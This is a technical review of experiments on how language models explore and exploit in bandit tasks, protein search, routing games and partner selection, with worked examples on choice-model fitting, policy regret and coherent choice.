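*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) is the closest thing to a bandit test of a model from the second half of 2026. It tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in a simulated laboratory search for a good protein. Each candidate is one of 160,000 possible four-letter strings. The agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one on a new candidate or on one it has already measured. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value.

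At the end, the agent nominates one candidate, and only that candidate's true value counts. The task differs from minimizing regret because measuring a bad candidate wastes a measurement but carries no other penalty. Theorists call this kind of problem best-arm identification.

Karim and Keon divide an agent's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the difference between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the difference between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) had already proposed a similar division, based on the return from optimally exploiting what an agent has found.

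The table shows the share of measurements that went to candidates the agent had already ordered, and the true value of its final choice. The best possible value is 8.76. One set of candidates is computer-generated, and the other uses real data on the protein GB1, with the letters scrambled so that models cannot rely on memory. The simple rule tries candidates one letter away from its current best and re-tests that best a fixed number of times per round.

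| Agent | Re-tests, generated | Final value, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final value, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated candidates, every model did somewhat worse than the simple rule. Starting from a known candidate worth 6.87, the rule closed a little over half of the gap to the best possible value, while the models closed 40% to 47%. The researchers chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best, which gave it an advantage. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average, though its lead over the rule is uncertain.

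Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 fell short mainly because they explored poorly. On the generated candidates, the best one they measured was 0.94 to 1.04 below the best possible, compared with 0.67 for the rule. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured. Even when readings were exact and a second reading added nothing, they used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests, so noise does not explain all of their re-testing.

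GPT-6.1 Sol had about the same exploration loss as those three models, although it re-tested much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule but lost 0.38 through selection, compared with 0.23 for the rule. In 78% of its runs on the generated candidates, Gemini had measured its final choice only once, so it often nominated a candidate that had scored well by chance.

The three models that re-tested most seem to have run out of new candidates to propose. Only 7% of the strings work, and the simulation rejects orders for the rest. After four rejections in a row, the agent loses the measurement. On the generated candidates, about 26% of the strings one letter away from a working string also work, so an agent guessing among them would lose a measurement about 30% of the time, a risk it avoids by re-testing.

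A summary of past readings, which had seemed to help GPT-4 on the five-armed bandit, changed the three models' share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates reduced that share sharply. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per run without the list, and their final values rose by more than three points with it. The program that wrote the list also ranked the candidates by predicted value, so some of the improvement may have come from its predictions.

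The models in Harris and Slivkins's tests had no trouble proposing films or titles, because they could tell from the names what the options were. Scrambled letters don't carry that information, so a model has to work out from the readings which new strings are promising. The earlier study *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* suggests that information about uncertainty can also help. Reasoning models tended to make more novel choices when they stated a stronger intention to explore, but only if they had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

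Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was harder to fix. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the generated candidates and used the last four measurements to re-test its leading candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss. By then the model had measured dozens of candidates only once, and four more measurements could check only a few of them.

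## Language models and people on the same bandits

Karim and Keon built a task in which exploration and selection can be measured separately. Psychologists more often take the choices from an ordinary bandit run and fit a formula that predicts each one from the rewards so far. They treat the fitted numbers as a description of the player's strategy. Researchers now also fit such formulas to language models' choices, which lets them compare the models with people who played the same kind of bandit.

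### A formula for choices

In the simplest version, the player keeps a value V(a) for each arm. After a reward r, the chosen arm's value moves part of the way towards it:

V(a) ← V(a) + A·[r − V(a)].

A is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. At 1, only the latest reward counts toward the chosen arm's value, and near 0, a single reward changes that value little. The values of the other arms don't change. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on animal conditioning.

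A second equation turns values into choices. For two arms, X and Y, the probability of choosing X is

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), with D = τ·[V(X) − V(Y)] + φ·[U(X) − U(Y)].

Here U(a) is the player's uncertainty about arm a. The inverse temperature, τ, measures how consistently the player picks the arm with the higher value. When τ is low, the player explores randomly, sometimes taking the worse-looking arm regardless of how much there is to learn from it. φ measures directed exploration. The player favors the less familiar arm if φ is positive, as UCB does, and avoids it if φ is negative.

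Suppose X has a value of 0.5 and pays 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, its value rises to 0.6. Let Y have a value of 0.4, with uncertainties of 0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y. The next choice then depends on the two parameters as follows:

| τ | φ | D | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −5 | 2 | 88% |

The first and fourth rows look much alike, although one player chooses almost at random and the other weighs a better record against a less familiar arm. A single choice cannot distinguish the two players, but many rounds can, because only the second player's choices vary with uncertainty about the arms.

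The uncertainty usually comes from a Bayesian version of the learning rule. If the player's belief about an arm has variance s² and the rewards have noise with variance n², the learning rate is s²/(s² + n²). For example, when s² is 4 and n² is 16, the learning rate is 0.2, and one reward cuts the belief's variance from 4 to 3.2. When the arms' means drift, old rewards become less informative, so the variance grows while the player leaves an arm alone. Returning to a neglected arm is therefore more valuable than in a stable bandit.

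### Stable and changing rewards

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted choice models to people, language models and bandit algorithms. They used a simple bandit with stable rewards and a more complex one with changing rewards, both taken from experiments in cognitive science and psychiatry. To test the effect of reasoning, they prompted some models to think before choosing and also tested models trained to do so.

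Reasoning made the language models explore more like people, who mix random and directed exploration. When rewards were stable, the models that reasoned used about as much of each as people did. Zhang and colleagues found that these models adapted less well than people when rewards changed, especially in directed exploration, even in some cases where their regret was similar.

Two different strategies can end with the same regret. In a made-up example, arm A yields 60 in each of 100 rounds, while arm B yields 40 in each of the first 80 rounds and 80 in each of the last 20. One player always picks A, never notices that B has improved, and loses 20 in each of the last 20 rounds, or 400 in all. Another player picks A but checks B every fifth round. This player loses 320 on the 16 checks before the change and another 80 by picking A in rounds 81 to 84, then finds in round 85 that B has improved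 and stays with it. Measured against the better arm in each round, both players have a regret of 400.

If B's reward had stayed at 80 for another hundred rounds, the first player's regret would have grown by 2,000 and the second player's would have stayed the same. Equal regret on one changing bandit is therefore poor evidence that two players would do equally well on one whose changes last longer.

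Language models do use directed exploration in some tasks. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared them with people on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people; OpenAI's o1 was the exception. The weaker models relied mainly on uncertainty to guide their choices, while people balanced it against other considerations. Untried combinations are easy to find in an open-ended game and often worthless, so seeking them out is not enough to do well.

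### Two arms and one-letter answers

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in a game where a space explorer looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason. In one condition, both planets paid off with probability 0.25. In the other, X paid off with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 rounds for every combination of condition and setting.

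When the two planets were equally good, the models' choices were balanced on average but lopsided within individual runs. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 that would result if every run stuck to a single planet. People in an earlier experiment had a standard deviation of 0.18. At temperature 0, each model chose one planet at least 80 times out of 100 in at least 90% of its runs. After a round without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time.

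With unequal planets, the best settings earned between 72 and 75 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. This result makes the models look better than it should, because they tended to start with X, which was the better planet. The paper includes no condition in which Y was better, where the same tendency would have started them on the worse planet.

The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost always just below 5, the highest value the fit allowed. The researchers interpret these values to mean that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so an early preference becomes fixed before later evidence can change it.

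Slow learning alone is not a fault when rewards are stable. An agent that keeps a plain average of each arm's rewards has a learning rate of 1/n on that arm's nth trial, so the rate is 0.1 by the tenth trial and keeps falling. Slow learning causes harm when the agent also chooses so consistently that it never tries the other arm.

The ceiling on the inverse temperature is a larger problem. If gold counts as 1 and no gold as 0, as in the reported totals, a planet that the model always visits has a value of about 0.25, and one that it has never visited has a value of 0. At τ = 5, the formula gives the familiar planet a probability of about 78%, so the model should switch in roughly one round in five. A switching rate of 3% would require a τ of about 14. The fit therefore understates how rigid the choices were, and the learning rates may also be off because they were fitted under this limit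 and had to compensate for it.

The researchers maintain that the ceiling reflects real determinism, but they also suggest adding a term for repeating the last choice to check whether the formula is wrong. This term could matter a great deal because, without it, a model that repeats its choices out of habit, as the smallest Gemma 2 did, would be indistinguishable from one that follows its value estimates very closely.

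### What a higher sampling temperature changes

The researchers also varied the randomness of the output, using temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, and concluded that this changed how the behavior looked but not the underlying strategy. When the answer is one letter, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds. A model that gives X a probability of 99% at temperature 1 would then choose it 91% of the time, and one that gives X 99.99% would still choose it 99% of the time. The order of preference stays the same, and the extra choices of Y are no more frequent when Y is worth checking.

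Two of the four settings could hardly have produced different choices, because both used a top-p of 0.5. This limit keeps only the most probable answers until their combined probability reaches one half. If either letter has more than half the probability, the model always gives that letter, whatever the temperature.

In the most random setting, with temperature 2 and no top-p limit, DeepSeek switched after about 15% of its losses on the equal planets. By the same rough calculation as before, that corresponds to a τ of about 7, half the earlier figure of 14, as expected from doubling the temperature. Both values lie above the ceiling of 5, so the fit could not have detected the change. The steady fitted value is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, although temperature does add only random exploration.

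Gemini was an exception. On the unequal planets, it chose the better one 98% of the time at temperature 0 but 65% of the time in the most random setting. Its rewards fell from 74 to 50, and its fitted τ dropped to about 0.9. Choosing the worse planet more often explains most of the lost reward. The researchers attribute the loss to invalid answers, but these made up around 2% of the total and could directly account for at most about two lost rewards.

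Random choices can still help an agent that would otherwise be stuck, because each one adds a result to the history. In the experiments with DORA Explorer, a higher temperature alone ended Llama's suffix failures. How much a random choice helps depends on whether the model then acts on the result.

### Similar scores by different routes

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) removed rewards from the exploration stage. One of four buttons shows red with probability 0.9, and the other three with probability 0.5. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then has to name the biased one; only this final answer counts. Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 games in every condition.

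An ideal player would succeed in 67.8% of games. People averaged about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. To explain the shortfall, the researchers kept each player's button presses and had a program draw the best conclusion from them. The gap between the ideal player's success rate and the program's was due to poor sampling, and the gap between the program's and the player's was due to poor inference.

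People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight reasoning models, set to reason at length, lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Every model tested sampled worse than people did. Compared with low reasoning effort, long reasoning cut the eight models' inference loss by 10.9 points but their sampling loss by only 3.0.

This poor sampling is a different fault from settling too early. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best strategy in their game is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, which would look greedy in a bandit. The models pressed that button less often than people did, even though they could usually identify it when asked for a final answer. The results are therefore consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models still fall short in gathering information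 even when they reason, but they do not show that models are not drawn to unfamiliar options.

The researchers' choice model has a memory parameter instead of a learning rate. When the parameter is zero, all evidence counts equally. Negative values give early evidence more weight. At −0.2, for example, the tenth round gets about a sixth of the first round's weight. Longer reasoning generally moved the parameter towards zero and made the final answers follow the evidence more closely.

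### Whether the fitted numbers describe a process

These formulas come from the study of people and animals, who have to carry a value from one trial to the next. A language model usually has every past reward in its prompt when it chooses, so it doesn't need to keep a running value. Its "learning rate" may only summarize how much weight recent results received, and very different computations could produce the same rate.

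The fitted parameters can also misrepresent behavior. Standard UCB measures an arm's uncertainty by how often it has tried the arm, while a formula made for drifting rewards also counts how long ago it did so. If a researcher fits such a formula to UCB's choices in a changing bandit, an arm that UCB tried often but long ago counts as uncertain, even though UCB gives it only a small bonus. When UCB passes over that arm, the fitted parameters may make this look like avoiding uncertainty. A language model may also track uncertainty differently from the formula, so a low or negative φ in a changing bandit does not by itself show that the model lacks directed exploration.

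A fitted model is more credible if it predicts something beyond the choices it was fitted to. Guiomar and colleagues' model predicted unseen games better than each player's overall button frequencies did, for all 38 profiles of people and machines they fitted. This is a low bar, because those frequencies don't change with the evidence. A stronger result is that games simulated from the fitted parameters closely reproduced how much each player lost through inference (a correlation of 0.95) and, somewhat less closely, how much each lost through sampling (0.75).

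*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an older study, used a harder test. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral learned about options in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and then chose between options from different groups without further feedback. The paper's formula for an option's value mixes its absolute payoff with its standing in its group. Suppose payoffs range from 10 to 40. An option that pays 30 next to one that pays 34 has an absolute score of 0.67 and a relative score of 0. An option that pays 15 next to one that pays 12 has an absolute score of 0.17 and a relative score of 1. With equal weights, their values are 0.33 and 0.58, so the agent will later prefer the option that pays 15.

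The models made mistakes of this kind. When the prompt stated which option had paid more in each round, accuracy rose from 75% to 82% on the original groups and fell from 77% to 73% on the new combinations. A formula that used only absolute values would not predict that trade-off. The result supports relative valuation as a description of the models' behavior, whatever computation produced it.

Guiomar and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b during play and found the average pattern associated with each button. In one game, the evidence began to favor button A instead of button C around round 11. With long reasoning, the activity moved from C's pattern to A's within a few rounds, and with short reasoning it stayed near C's, as the fitted parameters had predicted. But the patterns were defined by the model's own choices, so the activity would approach A's pattern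 whenever the model began to choose A, regardless of the process behind that choice. The researchers call the evidence correlational and propose altering the activity directly to test whether the choices change.

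## Repeated play among language models: routing games and choosing partners

Other agents react to a player's choices, unlike the arms of an ordinary bandit. When those agents are also language models, each one adapts to the others while they adapt to it. The matrix games in which GPT-4 had low regret involved at most four players. One later study used a road network shared by 18 drivers, and another used groups in which each agent chooses whom to consult.

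### Eighteen drivers and a free bridge

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. They copied the design from an earlier laboratory experiment with people. In the first network, Game A, drivers travel from O to D through either L or R. Each route costs a driver 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it. Drivers start each round with 400 points and keep what remains.

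If nine drivers take each route, everyone pays 300, and a driver who switched would pay 310. This split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by switching alone.

Game B adds a free bridge from L to R. The new route, O-L-R-D, uses the two road segments that get congested and avoids the two with a fixed cost of 210. A congested segment costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it, so the bridge route always costs at least 30 points less than either outer route. In equilibrium everyone takes the bridge, and each driver's cost is 180 + 180 = 360, although it would be 300 if they split evenly between the outer routes. Economists call this Braess's paradox.

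### Eight ways of writing the history

Goodyear and colleagues varied the history in each prompt in three ways:

- **Format:** the full chat contains all earlier messages, including the model's own written reasoning. The summary lists the results of each round without the model's earlier replies.
- **Feedback:** the history gives either the driver's payoff in each round or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route given what the others did.
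- **Other drivers:** the history gives either the driver's own choices alone or also the number of drivers on each route.

Suppose a driver in Game A shares its route with ten others while seven take the other route. Its cost is 320. If it had switched, it would have been one of eight drivers on the other route, with a cost of 290, so its regret for that round is 30. The total over all rounds is dynamic regret, because each choice is compared with the best route in that round.

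The summary still lists every round, so it is closer to a raw history than to the table of averages GPT-4 had on the five-armed bandit. It differs from the full chat mainly because it omits the model's earlier reasoning.

The table shows how many of the 18 drivers took the bridge in Game B, averaged over all rounds.

| Content of the history | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
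| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Play came closest to equilibrium when each driver was given a summary of its own choices and regrets. When drivers were given the full chat, payoffs and everyone's choices, fewer of them took the bridge than the six expected from random choice. Yet every prompt included the cost formulas, so a driver could work out in the first round that the bridge always cost less.

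In the earlier experiment with people, an average of 14.8 drivers took the bridge. Two no-regret algorithms, Exp3 and exponential weights, averaged 13.8 and 13.9. With the best prompts, GPT-4o did better than both, but this does not show that it learned faster. GPT-4o was given the cost formulas, whereas the algorithms started with no information about the costs and had to learn from results.

Regret feedback also makes the best route in Game B much easier to find, because a program has already compared the routes. Every trip over the bridge has a regret of 0 and every other trip has a regret of at least 30, so the driver only has to notice which route always shows a zero.

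In Game A, where no route is always best, the choice between payoffs and regrets had mixed effects, and the format mattered more. With summaries, an average of about 40% of the drivers were on the emptier route, close to the 41% expected if every driver tossed a coin. With the full chat, the average was only about 15%. A split of 15% to 85% gives drivers an average cost of 344, compared with 305 for coin tosses.

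The problem with the full chat resembles the trap for follow-the-leader. If most drivers took one route in the last round, each has a reason to switch, but drivers who reason alike will all switch together. In the extreme case, all 18 take the same route, switch together every round, and pay 390 each time. Goodyear and colleagues found replies that fit this pattern. With the full chat, GPT-4o often considered only the latest round, and it sometimes predicted that other drivers would move to a route and then moved there too. These replies are only illustrations, because the comparison covers one agent's last round in one run of each condition.

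More information about the other drivers also led to more switching in both games. An agent that knows the cost formulas and the number of drivers on each route can calculate what every route would have cost, so it has full-information feedback. The agents with the most information did worse, so their main problem was how they used the history. Goodyear and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and one pair of networks, and newer reasoning models may handle the full chat better.

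### Delegating to one of two peers

The delegation test by Choi and colleagues, in which GPT-5 often settled on the worse of two helpers, also included GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 rounds, with helpers simulated by a program. The prompt included each helper's record and a reminder that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored.

In most runs, the model ended up choosing the better helper either almost always or almost never. UCB's runs formed a single cluster towards the better helper. The split remained when the researchers varied the first helper's success rate from 10% to 90% and kept the second at 50%. Qwen often gave nearly every question to the first helper even when it was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one helper.

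The helpers' success rates in the main test were 60% and 50%, so settling on the worse one is only weak evidence of poor judgment by itself. After 25 questions to each, the worse helper would have a record at least as good as the better one's in about 28% of runs. Using it for all 50 questions would give only five fewer correct answers on average than using the better one. The stronger evidence is that the models committed to a helper after a few rounds, when the records contained almost no information, and that Qwen stayed with a helper that was nearly always wrong.

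Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen could follow UCB, using helpers with success rates of 60% and 40%. They counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds:

| Who chooses, and with what help | Runs locked in on the worse helper | Reported regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen, with UCB's formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Qwen, with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
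| UCB itself | 0% | 9.8 |

The regret figures probably count choices of the worse helper, since regret can be at most 10 over 50 rounds with a gap of 0.2. With the calculator, Qwen only had to pick the higher score, so the exploration came from the scaffold. The formula alone helped less, which suggests that Qwen had trouble doing the calculation, as small models did in the tests of the knowing-doing gap.

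### MACE: an algorithm picks the partner

The remedy that Choi and colleagues propose, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), takes the choice of partner away from the language model. For each possible partner, a program predicts the reward from several features:

- how much the partner's last answer differs from the agent's own
- how unusual that answer is within the group
- the partner's past record
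- the number of the round

The program adds LinUCB's uncertainty bonus to each partner's score and picks the partner with the highest total. The language model then reads that partner's answer and revises its own.

The reward is the average of the agent's new score and its improvement. Changing a wrong answer to a right one gives a reward of 1, keeping a right answer gives 0.5, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gives −0.5. The program therefore needs the correct answers while it learns.

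The researchers tested MACE with real models as partners. In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. Each copy held one of ten passages, eight of them irrelevant, and the researchers reassigned the passages for every question. In two other tests, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B worked on difficult mathematics problems from Math500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Agents consulted one partner per round, for five rounds on HotpotQA and three on the other two tests.

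MACE learned on the first half of the questions, then applied what it had learned to the second half without further updates. The table shows the average accuracy of the agents' final answers on the second half.

| How agents get partners | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| The model chooses | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Random | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
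| Fixed neighbor | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

When the models chose for themselves, they had the same features as MACE and instructions to balance exploration and exploitation. In the first half of HotpotQA, they still did worse than random choice, with 22.6% correct compared with 27.3%, while MACE reached 31.3%. Without its exploration bonus, MACE fell to 21.0%.

In HotpotQA, unlike in an ordinary bandit, no partner is best over many questions. Different partners hold the useful passages each time, so an agent that always consults the same one does worse because it misses the passages the others hold. MACE's bonus may help here largely by varying the agents' choices, which spreads more of the passages through the group.

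In the mixed groups, some partners are better than others, and most of the gain went to the weaker models. On Math500, Llama's final accuracy was 69% with MACE and 53% when it chose its own partners. GPT-5's was 88% with MACE, 87% when it chose its own partners and 89% with random partners. On GPQA, GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds. Qwen had the best initial answers of the three available partners, with 35% correct compared with 28% and 10%. Choi and colleagues present GPT-5's choice as premature commitment to an arbitrary favorite, but GPT-5 may have stopped exploring early and still picked the right partner.

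Exploration helps less when the partners are similar. In a stronger group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, regret on GPQA was about the same with MACE as when the models chose for themselves. Final accuracy in the second half was 76.5% with MACE and 72.2% without it, but with only 99 questions this gap may be noise.

Choi and colleagues prove that MACE's expected regret grows no faster than about √T log T if the reward is a fixed linear function of the features plus noise. Their regret measure compares each choice with the best partner in that round. It does not count how earlier choices changed what the partners now know, although partners in these groups keep revising their answers as they read one another's. They also tried a version of MACE that credits choices for later rewards, but it had no consistent advantage.

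### Tit-for-tat and policy regret

Ordinary regret has the same gap in any game where opponents respond. Suppose a player faces an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. Cooperating with a defector gives 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the player's previous move.

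A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against those same moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 3, so defection was the best fixed action and the player's regret is zero. But if the player had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

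Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to count such reactions. Let ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the player's loss in round t, which may depend on all of its actions so far. Then

Policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

The second sum is the loss from playing a in every round, with the opponent reacting to that history. Ordinary regret uses ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), which changes only the current action and keeps the earlier actions as they were played.

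The table compares the two measures for players who face tit-for-tat.

| Player | Earned | Best fixed action against the same moves | Regret | Best fixed action if tit-for-tat reacts | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The measures rank the two players in opposite order. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret is meaningful when the opponent ignores the player's actions but has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

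Goodyear and colleagues, like the researchers who tested GPT-4 in matrix games, held the other players' choices fixed when they computed regret. This matters less with 18 drivers, where one driver's choice changes a route's cost by only 10 points, than in a two-player game. Policy regret is also harder to measure, because it requires knowing how the opponent would have responded to moves the player never made. An experimenter could find this out by rerunning the game if the opponent is a language model.

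### When low policy regret is possible

Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent's memory is limited, they can convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) helps explain why memory matters. If an opponent responds only to the player's last m strategies (m is 1 for tit-for-tat), its response settles once the player has played the same strategy m times in a row. The player can then find out how well that strategy does in the long run.

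In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) extend the idea with repeated policy regret, which compares the player with a stronger set of strategies that can respond to the history and change over time. Against tit-for-tat in the example above, the best such strategy cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, earning 302. Two players who both use tit-for-tat earn 300 each, so each has a repeated policy regret of 2 however long the game lasts, while their ordinary regret grows by 2 each round.

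Liu and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee sublinear repeated policy regret unless both the comparison strategies and the opponents are restricted. The comparison strategies must not change too quickly, and neither they nor the opponents may remember the past perfectly. One proof uses two possible opponents, each of which decides from the player's first move whether to cooperate or defect for the rest of the game. One cooperates if that move was cooperation, and the other cooperates if it was defection. Whatever probabilities the player uses in the first round, at least one of these opponents will defect from then on with a probability of at least one half. A comparison strategy that makes the right first move against that opponent gets cooperation for the rest of the game.

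They also give an algorithm that achieves sublinear repeated policy regret under stricter conditions. All players must remember only a fixed number of rounds and give every action some minimum probability, and the opponents must change their strategies slowly. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional random mistakes would meet these conditions. However, the algorithm uses the opponents' full strategies from earlier rounds, including what they would have done after histories that never occurred. A language model in a repeated game usually sees only the actual moves.

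### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

When every player has sublinear ordinary regret, play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. The group can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

The routing game works the same way. In Game B, each round on an outer route adds at least 30 points to a driver's regret relative to always taking the bridge, so a driver whose regret averages 3 points per round can spend at most one round in ten on an outer route. If all drivers reduce their regret to zero, they all take the bridge and lose 360 points each instead of 300. Goodyear and colleagues found that summaries, which brought GPT-4o closer to equilibrium, generally lowered its payoffs in Game B. Training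 for low swap regret would not help in either game, because the stricter kind of equilibrium it leads to is the same equilibrium in these games.

Other games have both good and bad equilibria. In the stag hunt that Liu and colleagues use, two players who hunt a stag together earn 1 each, and two who hunt hares earn 0.5 each. If only one player hunts the stag, that player earns 0.1 and the other, who hunts hares, earns 0.8. Two players who always hunt hares have no regret, because a player who switched to the stag alone would earn 0.1 instead of 0.5.

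Liu and colleagues show that low repeated policy regret for all players leads to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game itself, in which strategies such as tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation. In simulations of the stag hunt, simple learning programs that minimized a local version of this regret tended towards hunting the stag together. But low policy regret does not guarantee cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who defect whatever happens also have zero policy regret, because no strategy can earn more than 1 per round against such an opponent.

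## What the regret results show about coherent choice

Policy regret corrects a fault that ordinary regret has in games, but both measure lost reward rather than coherence, which is whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. A perfectly consistent agent can lose much more reward than one that contradicts itself.

### The axioms

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the formal theory of coherent choice to Ramsey in 1931 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version concerns lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

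- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a utility and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. In a bandit, the agent isn't told the probabilities, so theorists use Savage's later axioms, which imply beliefs as well as utilities.

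Coherence does not require accurate beliefs. Someone who is certain that the red button is best and presses it a hundred times is coherent. Some belief of this kind can explain almost any single run of a bandit, so evidence against coherence has to come from comparing choices across histories or prompts. Two comparisons are especially useful. A coherent agent never knowingly takes a strictly dominated option, which is one that is worse than another in every circumstance. It also makes the same choice whenever it has the same information, except when options are tied.

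### Low regret without coherence

A no-regret guarantee limits the average loss per round but does not constrain any individual choice. Suppose an agent follows exponential weights, except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it knowingly picks a strictly dominated option. It does this at most √T times in T rounds. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each lapse adds at most 1 to its regret, so its regret still grows no faster than about √T. The agent is therefore a no-regret learner, but if it wants more reward, no beliefs can explain the lapses.

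In a stochastic bandit, sublinear regret forces the share of suboptimal choices towards zero, but it may not do so in games. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that players can satisfy the no-regret condition while using only strictly dominated actions.

A player can have negative regret and still waste part of its earnings in every round. Suppose two players each name heads or tails and earn 1 if they match, and each may also pay a fee of 0.2 that buys nothing. If they alternate between heads and tails together and both pay the fee every time, each earns 0.8 per round. Against the same moves, always naming heads without the fee would have earned 0.5 per round. After 100 rounds each player's regret is therefore −30, although each has wasted 20 on fees. The waste shows up in swap regret, which compares "heads with the fee" with "heads without the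 fee" in the rounds where the player chose heads and paid.

Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, conclude that the guarantee can provide "the veneer of rational behavior but not the substance". Some algorithms do better than the guarantee requires. Exponential weights, for example, would soon stop choosing actions with the fee, because the gap in total loss between each of them and the same action without the fee grows every round. But an experimenter who knows only that a language model's regret was low cannot assume that the model works like exponential weights.

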